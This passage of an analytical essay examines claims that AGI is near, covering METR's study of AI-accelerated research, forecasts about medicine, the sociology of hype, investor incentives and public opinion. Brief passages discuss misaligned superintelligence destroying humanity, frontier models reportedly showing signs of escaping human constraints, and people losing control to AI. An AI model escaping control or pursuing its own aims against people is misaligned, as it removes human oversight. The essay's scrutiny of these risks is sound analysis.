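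The best evidence on this comes from METR's study of Anthropic, which Lorica (2026) describes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. METR's staff examined internal records and interviewed about 15 employees over eleven weeks between August and October 2026. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They were confident that faster growth in the computing power used to train models did not explain the change. They tentatively attributed about 80% of the current speed-up to AI, though they thought other factors had mattered more in late 2025.

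"Twice as fast" is a rough figure. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, explains that METR's main public measurement uses a version of Epoch AI's combined benchmark index. Anthropic's scores rose about 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before. Different assumptions about how hard the benchmark tasks are give figures between 1.1 and 2.9, and METR thought most of those assumptions fitted the data about equally well. Lorica adds that the figure drops to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models. Anthropic's progress had also been rather slow before late 2025, which may exaggerate the later speed-up. METR did not try the unreleased models itself, and most of its evidence concerned tasks with clear answers.

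In informal polls, Anthropic's staff said that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their work. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) shows how staff could work 12 times faster while improving their models only twice as fast. Cotra took no part in her employer's assessment.

In a simplified version of Cotra's calculation, growth in training compute and better methods each supply half of normal progress. If compute keeps growing at its old rate, methods must improve three times as fast to double the overall rate of progress, since 0.5 + 1.5 = 2. Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. If labour and experiments matter equally, and the computing power for experiments stays the same, research output grows with the square root of labour, so tripling output takes nine times as much labour. Cotra raises her estimate to about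 ten times, because the easiest discoveries are made first.

The same assumptions give the labour needed for still faster progress:

| Overall progress compared with normal | Improvement in methods | Research labour |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 3 times | 9 times |
| 4 times | 7 times | 49 times |
| 10 times | 19 times | 361 times |

A company can run many copies of a model, and each new model does more per copy, so the figures in the last column may be easier to reach than they look. If this labour grows fast enough, the acceleration compounds, and Cotra calculates that a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. But the copies use computing power that experiments also need, and the table doesn't account for new ideas getting harder to find.

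METR's study is therefore good evidence that AI is speeding up AI research, but much weaker evidence of an explosion. One doubling of the pace could be the start of a runaway process or a one-time increase. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, so outsiders cannot judge how thoroughly METR looked or what it found.

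### A century of biology in ten years

Biology is the easiest field in which to examine whether a lack of intelligence is what limits progress. Amodei's central forecast is that powerful AI could compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10. He argues that roughly one major discovery a year, usually a new tool or technique, drives more than half of the field's progress. Often someone could have made the discovery earlier. Biologists knew about the bacterial defence system behind CRISPR in the 1980s, for example, but took another 25 years to turn it into a gene-editing method. Amodei concludes that a larger number of clever researchers could make such discoveries at least ten times as often.

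A faster rate of discovery is not enough if other steps stay slow. Let r be the share of a project's time that AI cannot shorten, and let AI do the rest s times as fast. Then

overall speed-up = 1 / (r + (1 − r)/s)

| Share of time AI cannot shorten | Rest done 10 times as fast | Rest done 100 times as fast | Rest done instantly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 6.9 times | 16.8 times | 20 times |
| 10% | 5.3 times | 9.2 times | 10 times |
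| 20% | 3.6 times | 4.8 times | 5 times |
| 50% | 1.8 times | 2.0 times | 2 times |

A process can become ten times faster only if the steps that cannot be sped up take less than a tenth of the total time. Suppose a drug takes 12 years to develop, including seven for clinical trials and approval. If AI did all the earlier work instantly, the drug would still take seven years, which is only 1.7 times faster.

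Amodei knows this and expects trials to get shorter. He says they are slow mostly because they have to measure the effects of drugs that barely work, and he points out that regulators approved the mRNA vaccines against COVID in nine months. If trials and approval took one year, the drug in the example would arrive 12 times as fast. His forecast therefore depends on AI finding treatments with large, obvious effects. The vaccines were also unusually easy to test, because the virus spread so fast that researchers could soon see which volunteers were protected. To test a drug meant to prevent Alzheimer's, researchers must wait for healthy people to develop the disease, unless they find an early sign that reliably predicts it.

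The formula applies to steps that have to happen one after another. Amodei thinks many discoveries, perhaps most, do not depend on one another, so laboratories could pursue them all at once. With enough patients, doctors and money, a hundred trials running side by side could produce a hundred drugs in the time of one, even if no single trial became shorter.

Some items on his list go beyond the trends he cites. He writes that cancer death rates have fallen by about 2% a year and that this puts people on track to eliminate most cancer this century. At that pace, the death rate would fall by 64% in 50 years and 87% in 100. A 95% fall would take almost 150 years.

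The lifespan of 150 has the least support. Amodei calls it "on trend" because life expectancy rose from about 40 to about 75 in the twentieth century. As he admits, that rise came mostly from preventing early deaths, especially among children. In the United States, a 65-year-old could expect to live about 12 more years in 1900 and about 18 in 2000. Another century at that rate would add about six years to old age, far short of the 75 needed to reach 150. The longest verified human life lasted 122 years. Amodei also mentions turtles that live for two centuries and drugs that lengthen the lives of rats. These suggest that ageing can be slowed, but not how to slow it in people.

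### Who would get the cures?

Altman and Amodei are less sure that the gains will reach everyone. In *The Intelligence Age*, Altman warned that if people do not build enough chips and power stations, AI will become mostly a tool for the rich and something nations fight wars over. Amodei wrote that he was less confident that AI would reduce poverty and inequality than that it would invent things, because economies depend on working institutions and on what people will accept.

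He is more hopeful about medicine, because people usually adopt good drugs once they exist. But effective combination treatment for HIV became available in 1996 at more than $10,000 per patient a year, and most Africans who needed it waited until well into the 2000s. Millions had died by the time cheap generic versions, foreign aid and political pressure made it affordable. More intelligence in the laboratory would not have shortened that wait by much, because the drugs already worked.

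### Heaven, algorithms and eugenics

The religion scholar Robert Geraci, in *Apocalyptic AI* (2010), compared popular books by Kurzweil and the roboticist Hans Moravec with ancient Jewish and Christian writings about the end of the world. In both, he found people who feel out of place in a corrupt world, expect a perfect one to replace it soon, and hope to enter it in purified bodies. For Moravec and Kurzweil, the corruption is biological, since humans learn slowly and die, and the purified bodies are machines or software.

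In a 2020 paper on how ordinary people talk about AI, the anthropologist Beth Singler studied tweets whose writers called themselves "blessed by the algorithm", usually after a platform had brought them an audience or other good luck. Many were joking, but Singler argued that such phrases treat an algorithm as a remote power that hands out favours, and that secular people use them too.

Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres are much more hostile. In a 2024 paper they grouped seven movements under the acronym TESCREAL: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. They argue that all seven descend from Anglo-American eugenics and share its ambition to produce a superior humanity and its readiness to rank people by intelligence. Some of these connections are real. Julian Huxley, who popularised the word "transhumanism" in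 the 1950s, was president of the British Eugenics Society. The AGI pioneer Ben Goertzel has written a cosmist manifesto.

However, the movements' shared history does not show what their current members believe. Some effective altruists work at AI companies, while others campaign to stop those companies. Many people who want AI to cure cancer have never heard of any of the seven movements.

A forecast that resembles a religious hope can still be true. People prayed for centuries for an end to smallpox, and in 1980 the World Health Organization announced it. Whether clinical trials can take one year instead of seven depends on medicine, not on what anyone hopes. But the comparison is a useful warning about motives, because people who badly want to escape death may accept weak evidence that they can. One way to tell whether forecasters are doing this is to watch how they respond when a predicted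 date passes. Some religious groups have explained away failed prophecies and become more committed, while the *AI 2027* forecasters published their errors and changed their dates.

Amodei considers it dangerous to see "practical technological goals in essentially religious terms", and complains of AI leaders who talk like prophets. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei (2026) also criticizes "quasi-religious" thinking about the dangers of AI. However, his own company, Anthropic, described its vision of a better world as a "utopia ruled by god in a box" in an old product slide that came out in a lawsuit, according to Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*.

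### The same premises with extinction at the end

People who warn that AI could kill everyone usually accept that AI will do AI research, that it may improve itself very quickly, and that intelligence is extremely powerful. But they disagree with people who expect transcendence about what happens next. Good's 1965 prediction depended on keeping the machine under control, and they think nobody knows how to do that. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that developers train AI systems without being able to specify what goals the systems will end up pursuing. A superintelligence with slightly wrong aims could destroy people without hating them, simply because it had a use for the resources they live on.

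Good seems to have changed his mind as well. He began his 1965 paper by saying that human survival depended on building an ultraintelligent machine early. According to James Barrat's book *Our Final Invention*, Good wrote in 1998 that he now suspected "survival" should be replaced by "extinction".

Reactions to METR's study show how easily the same evidence can support either ending. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) took the study to mean that AI might fully automate its own improvement in less than a year, which he thought would likely "cause everyone to die". In September, Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years training models at OpenAI and Anthropic, announced his resignation in a post that drew 159 million views. In *The AI safety vibe shift*, Newton (2026) credits the post with making the risk of extinction central to public conversation.

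The hope that AGI will lift human limits depends on more conditions than the fear that it will cause a catastrophe. Curing most diseases takes laboratories, trials and a way to get drugs to patients, whereas a catastrophe only requires people to lose control of a capable enough system. Slow clinical trials are therefore a good reason to doubt Amodei's timetable, but not a reason to worry less about extinction. Evidence against an intelligence explosion would weaken both the hope and the fear, though a system could be dangerous without one.

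### Plenty without work

The promise that machines will do all the work and everyone will live well combines the transcendence and displacement narratives. Elon Musk told the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, in November 2023 that there would come a point when "no job is needed", and spoke of a universal high income. Two years later he predicted that work would be optional within 10 to 20 years. People might still work for pleasure, he said, as some grow vegetables they could buy in a shop. He also expected money to become irrelevant, which is hard to reconcile with a universal high income.

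In his 2021 essay *Moore's Law for Everything*, Altman proposed an annual tax of 2.5% on the value of large companies, payable in shares, and another of 2.5% on privately held land. The government would divide the proceeds equally among adults. He assumed that AI would greatly increase the value of companies and land, and calculated that within ten years each of 250 million Americans might receive about $13,500 a year, or some $3.4 trillion in total.

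So Musk and Altman accept much of the displacement narrative but add that people would receive payments. Whether people get what Cave and Dihal call ease, or obsolescence, depends on whether those payments start and continue. Workers today can strike or take their skills elsewhere, and governments depend on their taxes. If machines did all the work, people would lose this leverage just as they came to depend wholly on what the machines produced. They could still vote, in countries where votes count, and might own shares. Altman's plan would at least give them a legal claim to the wealth, whereas Musk has mostly left open who would pay.

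### The dispute over handing decisions to AI

Control of AI became a public dispute in November 2026, when Mills reported that some Anthropic employees believed humanity would hand authority to superintelligent systems, and in many cases should. She gave examples from Amodei's statements. He had said in February that people would want to turn "life-critical, safety-critical cases" over to AI. In *Machines of Loving Grace* he had imagined, as one possibility, an economy in which AI systems distribute resources according to what they think worth rewarding in humans. But he had also said that in many cases people would want to stay in charge even if they made worse decisions.

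The argument for handing decisions over to AI is simple where results are easy to compare. If self-driving cars kill far fewer people than human drivers do, someone who insists on human drivers is accepting extra deaths. Supporters extend this reasoning to medicine and disaster prevention.

Rival executives objected. Alexandr Wang of Meta wrote that people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI, and Altman called a gradual handover a "terrible idea". Musk predicted that people would become like pet Labradors, though he also backs brain implants that might let people keep up with AI.

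Amodei answered the same day that it was absurd to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. He wrote that AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes", even if some other arrangement were more efficient. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) reports that he said the story confused AI that governs society with AI that completes a task, such as driving a car or designing a drug. He also accused unnamed rivals of using slogans about human control while building much the same products. Axios stood by its story. Mustafa Suleyman, who leads AI at Microsoft, agreed with Amodei, according to *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’* (Constantin, 2026).

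Amodei's distinction is sound at the extremes. A car that takes a passenger to an address they chose has not taken over anything political. But a system that decides which patient gets the last hospital bed completes a task and also applies a rule about whose life comes first. People are still governing if they wrote that rule and can change it, but if the system worked out the rule for itself, it has begun to govern. An economy in which AI systems decide what to reward in humans would be well past that point.

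People can also lose control without anyone handing it over. The historian Yuval Noah Harari told an audience that his biggest fear was that within 5 to 20 years nobody would understand finance, politics or science any more. A parliament could keep its full legal power over an AI-run economy and still be unable to tell a good proposal from a bad one.

A few companies make the decisions that matter most at present, although nearly everyone in the dispute speaks of "people" or "humanity" staying in control. Their staff choose what a model should value and how much of the next model's development to leave to it. Brinsa points out that a model can already be helping to build its successor inside a laboratory while the public knows only the previous generation. Voters cannot control a system they have not heard of, so the democratic oversight that Amodei says he wants requires outside access such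 as METR's.

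## Why companies, investors and governments repeat the claim

Many of the claims that AGI is near come from companies that depend on investors who believe them. Critics often conclude that talk of AGI is a sales pitch, although a company can profit from a true claim, and some people make the same claims against their own interests. Sociologists have a more general explanation, which starts with how a promise affects the people who hear it.

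### How a promise can help to come true

Van Lente (1993), in *Promising technology*, argued that "promises are converted into requirements". An engineer begins with a broad promise about what a technology could do. Funders, users and regulators take an interest and turn the promise into specific targets. Once they have spent money on those targets, they expect the engineer to meet them. Good results strengthen the promise and bring in more support, while poor ones lead people to soften it or give up.

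Researchers call this field the sociology of expectations, after work such as *The sociology of expectations in science and technology* (Borup, Brown and colleagues, 2006). Its main idea is that a promise attracts investment, talent and legitimacy, which make the promise more likely to come true. Nerlich (2017) explains that describing a future in a certain way prompts actions in the present, such as investments, that bring it closer.

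Moore's law is the classic example. Gordon Moore, a co-founder of the chip maker Intel, predicted that engineers would keep fitting more circuits onto a chip at a regular rate, and for almost 40 years circuit density doubled every 18 to 24 months. MIT Technology Review describes how the industry set its own pace to keep up with the prediction, so that the two merged.

Similarly, the scaling curve of 2020 made it easier to raise money for bigger LLMs, and the abilities of those models then made the next promise easier to believe.

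However, the money does not always produce the technology, because paying for chips and staff cannot make the wrong method work. In the 1980s, partly out of fear that Japan would dominate AI, the Reagan administration spent a billion dollars on the Strategic Computing Initiative, which aimed at general advances in the field. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, points out that the initiative failed to meet even its own goals.

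### Hype, imaginaries, mistakes and lies

Hype is a promise about a technology that goes beyond the evidence and attracts attention, money or support. Suppose the head of an AI company tells investors that AI will do most office work within three years. If she has studied the evidence carefully and turns out to be wrong, she has made a mistake. If she thinks the claim is false, she is lying. Or she may not know whether it is true, and say it because investors like to hear it.

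In *Ask Me Anything!*, a 2024 preprint on the excitement about ChatGPT, Bareis considers this indifference typical of hype. He borrows the idea from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who used the word "bullshit" for what people say without caring whether it is true. A liar, by contrast, has to keep track of the truth in order to hide it. Bareis adds that no speaker can create hype alone, because journalists, users and investors have to pass it on.

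Indifference is hard to prove because it depends on what the speaker thinks. It is easier to compare the promise with the evidence, and by that test a sincere person can also spread hype.

A sociotechnical imaginary is a shared, publicly performed vision of a desirable future reached through technology. The term comes from Sheila Jasanoff and Sang-Hyun Kim, who used it to study how governments presented nuclear power, for example in the American "Atoms for Peace" programme. Such a vision combines predictions with a view of how people ought to live, so someone can reject it without disputing any of its predictions. It can also be sincere and partly correct.

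### Four moves in two essays

Barkett (2026), in *The Compulsory Imaginary*, applied this idea to the essays *The Intelligence Age* and *Machines of Loving Grace*. Altman's essay is about 1,000 words long and sounds like a prophecy, while Amodei's is about 10,000 words long and reads more like a scientific assessment. Barkett read them closely for how they present their claims, and found the same four rhetorical moves in both:

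- Self-exemption means criticising grand promises about AI and then making some. Amodei says he is often put off by AI leaders who talk like prophets, and goes on to predict the defeat of most diseases.
- Teleological naturalization presents AGI as the next stage of history instead of the result of choices. Altman runs through the Stone Age, the Agricultural Age and the Industrial Age to reach the Intelligence Age, and sums up decades of research and investment as "deep learning worked".
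- Qualified acknowledgment means admitting a problem and at once making it seem manageable. Altman grants that jobs will change, says he has no fear that people will run out of things to do, and brings in his lamplighter.
- Implicit indispensability makes the company seem necessary without presenting it as a business. Neither essay discusses competitors, revenue or investors, and "we" can mean humanity in one sentence and AI developers in the next.

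The two rivals have very different styles, so Barkett thinks their essays make similar moves partly because their companies are in the same position. He allows that imitation and market pressure may also have contributed. But he chose only two texts and did not compare them with essays by people who don't run AI companies. A campaigner for solar power, for example, might well make the first three moves too.

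The categories are also rather loose. Barkett's example of self-exemption in Altman's essay is a sentence admitting that the story will not be entirely positive, which looks more like qualified acknowledgment. He is also too hard on Amodei's concessions, some of which limit the forecast. For instance, Amodei rejects a transformation within days because experiments are slow. Barkett did not study readers, so he cannot say whether the essays persuaded anyone. He objects to Altman's and Amodei's visions taking the place of public deliberation, but does not argue that the two men are wrong.

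### Promises too distant to check

Excitement about a new product usually fades when the product disappoints. In *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, Belsunces Gonçalves (2025) tries to explain why excitement about AGI has lasted. He coins the term "deep hype" for promises to transform civilisation at some undefined future time. Nobody can check such promises now.

He examined statements by AGI's leading promoters and sorted the uncertainties in them into nine kinds. Four concern what AGI is, what people would use it for, when it would arrive and how it would make money. The other five concern its effects on government, the economy, relations between countries, human survival and ethics. In his view, these uncertainties let promoters replace a promise that has lost its appeal. The paper is mainly theoretical and does not explain how he chose the statements. It also wrongly places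 the pause letter of March 2023 after Altman's Senate testimony that May.

Claims with near dates seem to contradict Belsunces Gonçalves's account, because anyone can check them within a few years. Musk predicted AI smarter than any single person by the end of 2025, which has already proved wrong, and OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Belsunces Gonçalves replies that promoters present AGI as both near enough to need investment now and too distant for anyone to hold them to account.

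Deep hype describes some speakers well, such as Altman, who said in December 2025 that AGI had gone by and in July 2026 that it was very close. But claims are often hard to check because they don't define AGI, not because of their dates. A speaker who promises "AGI by 2027" without defining it takes little more risk than one who promises it by 2100, because in 2027 he can point to whatever exists and say that AGI has arrived. Deep hype is therefore a good description of vague claims, even those with near dates, but a poor one of forecasts that name a milestone and a year.

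### How the excitement spread

Bareis studied chatbot companies' websites, statements by 19 prominent technology figures and New York Times articles from November 2022 to August 2024. He identified four themes in the excitement about ChatGPT:

- chatbots as sources of knowledge, as in OpenAI's invitation to "Ask me anything!"
- chatbots as uncanny and manipulative
- a battle between technology giants
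- a future of either doom or salvation

The description of a battle came more from the newspaper than from the companies. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said the word "race" sometimes concerned him. This supports Bareis's point that hype needs other people to pass it on.

The study is interpretive. Bareis picked his final set of articles from hundreds of search results without saying how many he kept, and he did not look at investment figures. His list of prominent figures includes Hinton and Bengio, but a reader cannot tell from their public statements whether they cared if those statements were true. It is also hard to call a forecast exaggerated before the outcome is known. Bareis gives Bill Gates's 2023 claim that AI is as revolutionary as mobile phones and the internet as an example of overblown praise, but the claim looks much more reasonable in 2026.

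### What investors pay for

OpenAI raised up to $40 billion in April 2025, at a valuation of $300 billion, and another $122 billion in March 2026, at $852 billion. Anthropic then overtook it at $965 billion. *Anthropic* (Rolfes, 2026) sets out what the company's share prospectus would have to show to justify that price. Anthropic's revenue was running at about $47 billion a year, so investors valued it at about 20 times its yearly revenue, mostly because of the growth they expected.

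A made-up example shows why belief in AGI is worth so much to a company. Suppose a company would be worth $300 billion without AGI and $10 trillion if it built AGI. An investor who puts the chance of AGI at 2% should value the company, in billions of dollars, at

0.98 × 300 + 0.02 × 10,000 = 494

At 7%, the same calculation gives 979. An executive who raises investors' estimate by five percentage points therefore nearly doubles the company's value, even if the investors still think AGI is very unlikely.

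An AI company also gains more if investors think AGI is close, even if they are no more confident that it will come. An investor who requires a return of 15% a year would pay about $6.6 trillion today for a guaranteed $10 trillion in three years, but only about $2.5 trillion for the same amount in ten years.

### What talk of AGI pushes aside

The AI Now Institute argues that talk of AGI also helps companies win largely unrelated disputes. It calls AGI "the argument to end all other arguments", because a machine that could solve any problem seems to deserve priority over every other solution. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, has played down the harm data centres do to the climate by arguing that people are not organised to solve climate change and that AGI has the best chance of solving it. AI Now objects that this hides the need for political cooperation and practical help. It also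 argues that AGI talk gives technical experts more authority over fields they know little about, and less to people such as nurses who know how AI affects patient care.

AI Now gives examples of this crowding-out but does not measure it, and some of its claims are exaggerated. For example, it writes that companies "constantly assert" that AGI is months or weeks away, but neither source it cites, Altman's *Reflections* or Microsoft's *Sparks* paper, makes that claim.

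### The AGI clause

For almost seven years, whether AGI had arrived was also a contractual question between OpenAI and Microsoft. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, follows the terms from 2019 until they disappeared:

| Date | What the companies agreed |
|---|---|
| July 2019 | OpenAI would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" to Microsoft |
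| 2023 | AGI would reportedly count as achieved once OpenAI's systems could generate about $100 billion in profits |
| October 2025 | An independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI |
| April 2026 | OpenAI's payments would continue through 2030, whatever its technology achieved |

Until October 2025, OpenAI alone could decide when it had reached AGI, and Microsoft reportedly worried that it would do so too early, according to Fortune (2025). Microsoft could have lost its rights to OpenAI's later technology if OpenAI had declared AGI. Under the October terms, Microsoft kept access to OpenAI's models through 2032, even if they reached AGI, but its share of OpenAI's revenue would last only until a panel verified AGI, according to OpenAI. In April 2026, Microsoft (2026) announced that the revenue-share payments were now "independent of OpenAI’s technology progress"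 and capped in total. The Decoder reported that the AGI clause was gone.

OpenAI never formally declared AGI while a declaration could still free it from its obligations, although it should have if self-interest explained everything. The reported profit threshold, and later the expert panel, would have made an unfounded declaration useless, and a disputed one could have started a legal fight with Microsoft. Brockman announced the "AGI era" about four months after the clause had gone. The timing suggests that contracts affect when executives use the term, but it is weak evidence of what their models can do.

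### What self-interest does not explain

Some insiders held these views when there was little money to be made from them. Belsunces Gonçalves notes that in 2011 Shane Legg, who had proposed the term AGI a decade earlier, gave it a 50% chance of arriving by 2028. Legg already had a stake, since DeepMind was about a year old, but he gave the same estimate in 2023. It is therefore unlikely that he was adjusting his dates to suit each round of fundraising.

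Altman wrote in February 2015, months before OpenAI existed, that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival. OpenAI's founding statement that December said it was hard to fathom how much human-level AI could help or harm society, and hard to predict when it would come. These statements are good evidence that the founders sincerely thought AGI would matter, but weaker evidence that they thought it was near, because most of their confidence in early dates came later, along with better models and more money.

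People who expected AGI were also more likely to start AGI companies, so their belief led to their financial stake. People with a stake tend to believe in AGI, but this does not show that the stake produced the belief. The stake may still make the belief harder to give up.

Academics who aren't selling a chatbot have also changed their minds. *Creating certainty where there is none* (Garibay-Petersen, Lorimer and Menzat, 2025) quotes Bengio as saying in 2023 that he had thought the longer-term danger was too far off, until things "accelerated unexpectedly". But the AI Impacts surveys showed that researchers as a group expect AGI later than many company leaders do. The leaders' self-interest could explain this gap, but so could their inside knowledge of unreleased models.

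Garibay-Petersen and colleagues read 31 texts by technology commentators, including 13 by enthusiasts and 10 by people who expected catastrophe. They argue that constant urgency leaves citizens and politicians able only to react to AI, when they should be deciding how it develops. That is a reasonable concern even if AGI is near. They also thought the claims of rapid progress were overstated, partly because models struggled with unfamiliar problems and partly because critics had accused the makers of Devin, a programming agent, of faking a demonstration in 2024. LLMs have since made gains in programming and mathematics that undermine this judgement and would be very hard to explain if the promises had been only marketing.

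### When warnings are costly

A warning that harms the speaker should be better evidence of sincerity than a promise that helps them. Anthropic's prospectus of October 2026 looks like such a warning. In it, the company tells investors about "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and warns that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophe (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). The risks fill 93 of its 335 pages, compared with 38 of more than 250 in SpaceX's prospectus (Ortutay, 2026, *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*). *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) puts the section at 69,800 words, more than four times as long as Meta's.

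But American law requires companies to disclose their risks to investors, which gives them some protection if shareholders later sue. Anthropic also presents its share sale as a way to reduce the dangers of AI, so Ortutay is reporting a sales pitch as well as a warning. Nolan describes a clearer sacrifice. Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and Trump told federal agencies to stop using the models. This shows that the company will accept losses for some of its principles, but not that it believes AGI is near.

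Some people who say AGI may be near have been willing to lose money in order to speak freely. When Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, although he expected this to cost him shares that made up most of his family's wealth. OpenAI later dropped the threat to take back former employees' shares. Hinton gave up his job at Google to speak freely. Their choices do not show that their forecasts are right, but they make it implausible that either man was only looking for money.

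Critics reply that warnings can be advertising too. The AI Now Institute argues that talk of extinction makes flawed systems seem all-powerful and encourages people to adopt them. Audétat's *Promising Technosciences in the Economy of Attention* asks why pessimistic stories about AI have spread so successfully. Alarm does attract attention, but someone who counts both promises and warnings as marketing needs to say what an honest statement would look like. Otherwise, nothing an executive said could count as evidence against the explanation.

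### What a motive can settle

A speaker's motive affects how much a listener should learn from a claim, but it does not make the claim false. An estate agent who says house prices will rise wants to sell a house, but prices may rise anyway.

Suppose a listener gives a 20% chance that AGI is near. An executive with shares to sell would say so 90% of the time if it were true and 60% of the time if it were not. By Bayes' rule, which combines a prior estimate with new evidence, hearing the executive should raise the listener's estimate to

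(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.6) ≈ 27%

A more cautious academic might make the claim 60% of the time if it were true and 20% of the time if it were false. The same calculation gives 43%. If someone would make the claim whether or not it were true, their statement is not evidence for or against it, so the estimate should stay at 20%.

The same reasoning applies to sceptics, who may have books to sell and reputations to protect. When a speaker's testimony is worth little, listeners have to rely on evidence that does not depend on it, such as a proof others can check or a test run by an independent group.

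### Governments take up the vocabulary

Governments have their own reasons to repeat the claim. Ministers who expect AGI soon can justify spending on it, and they can justify moving quickly if they fear that a rival country will build it first. The AI Now Institute calls the US government, under both Joe Biden and Donald Trump, the "chief enabler" of American companies in the race to AGI. Trump has endorsed Stargate, a $500 billion data-centre project. A government that has backed a promise on this scale then has reason to defend it, much as Van Lente describes.

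Officials sometimes quote warnings about AI word for word. In a speech to the European Parliament in September 2023, European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen quoted the phrase "risk of extinction from AI" from the Center for AI Safety's statement, as Bareis notes.

On 29 September 2026 an American executive order told federal agencies to say "Super Intelligence" when they mean AI of any kind. The law firm Arnold & Porter explains in *What's In A Name?* (2026) that the order left the legal definition of AI unchanged. The official term therefore covers even a spam filter. A federal report on "Super Intelligence" does not claim that a superintelligent system exists, but a reader who has never heard of the order could easily think it does.

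Trump has adopted the term without a settled view of the technology. Fifteen days before the order, he called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax", according to the Associated Press's *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'* (2026). On 4 October he announced a task force called the "Super Intelligence Force", the Washington Examiner reported in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force'* (2026). In early November he said, "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China, according to Reuters's *Trump says AI risks can be managed* (2026). On 19 November he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", Bloomberg reported in *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026). He may have become more worried about AI, but these remarks give little idea of how soon he expects it to surpass people.

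In November 2026, Qiushi, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, published *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* The essay warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. According to *Trump on superintelligence* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative Chinese outlet.

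A warning from the Chinese Communist Party is independent evidence only if it draws on tests that Chinese researchers ran themselves. American companies' need for investors cannot easily explain such a warning, but the party has its own interest in controlling powerful technology, and Chinese officials can read the same American papers and essays as everyone else.

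## What the public hears and believes

Few people read Altman's essays or METR's reports. Most hear about AGI from the news, social media or people they know, mixed in with much else about AI. Polls suggest that far more people fear job losses from AI than believe machines will soon match people at everything.

### AI in the news and on social media

North American news coverage of AI is gloomier than coverage elsewhere. Piper and Pearman (2026), in *The Many Morals of AI*, collected articles published between January 2022 and September 2024 by 12 English-language news organisations in North America, China, India and the Middle East. Their search for "AI" or "artificial intelligence" found 48,201 articles, including some about Air India, and a filter reduced these to 8,924 that were about AI. They added 1,000 of the rejected articles from each region for comparison, for a total of 12,924.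 They then used two LLMs to write a one-sentence moral for each article, pick two or three keywords and label its tone.

Morals about scepticism, risk, exploitation and greed were typical of North American articles on AI, while those about development, prosperity and cooperation were more typical elsewhere. The models rated about 33% of the North American articles as negative, compared with 13–15% in the other regions. But North American articles on other subjects were even more negative, at about 41%.

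Cautionary morals were 15 percentage points more common in North American AI coverage than in coverage from elsewhere, and the gap shrank to 5 points when Piper and Pearman adjusted for tone. The adjusted figure may understate the gap, because warning about AI can itself make an article sound negative.

Piper and Pearman sorted morals into caution and innovation, which together covered half of the articles. They did not count stories about jobs, transcendence or catastrophe separately, so warnings about biased hiring software and about extinction both count as caution. They found that North American coverage was fairly positive about AI in healthcare and most negative about AI in politics.

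A much larger study gives a better idea of which stories circulate, though not of how often people hear each one. Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026), in *Method, Mind, and Morality*, analysed 371,312 newspaper articles from 2018 to mid-2024 and 1.39 million posts from verified Twitter accounts up to April 2023. Their program placed words used in similar contexts close together, then picked out clusters. A cluster on job replacement appeared in both the newspapers and the tweets. The tweets also had one on existential risk, and the words nearest its centre were "take over", "destroy", "utopia", "singularity" and "wipe out". People on Twitter evidently talk about salvation and destruction in much the same terms. The clusters that Anthis and colleagues chose to publish include ones on cancer and surgery but none on living forever or universal plenty.

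Anthis and colleagues also conducted 30 interviews with AI professionals in 2021 and 27 in 2023. Those who discussed the ethics of AI tended to stress either its benefits or its risks, and seldom both. One who worked on AI policy said in 2023 that he was having "a little bit of difficulty thinking beyond the weekend". Anthis and colleagues suspect that complicated messages lose their qualifications as they spread. Investors who hear that superintelligence is coming and that governments must therefore regulate it may remember only that it is coming. As an example, they note that Altman has credited Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wants AI development to slow down, with a critical part in the decision to start OpenAI. Their explanation is plausible, but they did not measure how any message affected its audience.

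Critics complain that public debate is mostly about what *WHO and artificial intelligence* calls "strong" narratives, such as the singularity, superintelligence and existential risk. Ordinary people seem to think of more familiar technology. Pew Research Center's *What do Americans think AI is?* (2026) reports on a February 2026 survey that asked 5,119 American adults which technology first came to mind when they thought of AI. Chatbots were the answer for 29%, and only 8% mentioned robots or science fiction such as *The Terminator*. Many people who answer poll questions about "AI" are therefore probably judging a product they have used.

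### How soon people expect AGI

The shortest public timeline comes from AIMS, a survey of American adults run by the non-profit Sentience Institute. *What Do People Think about Sentient AI?* (Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues, 2024) reports the answers of 1,099 people asked in mid-2023 how many years away they thought various kinds of AI were. Excluding people who answered "never", the median was two years for AGI and five years for both human-level AI and superintelligence.

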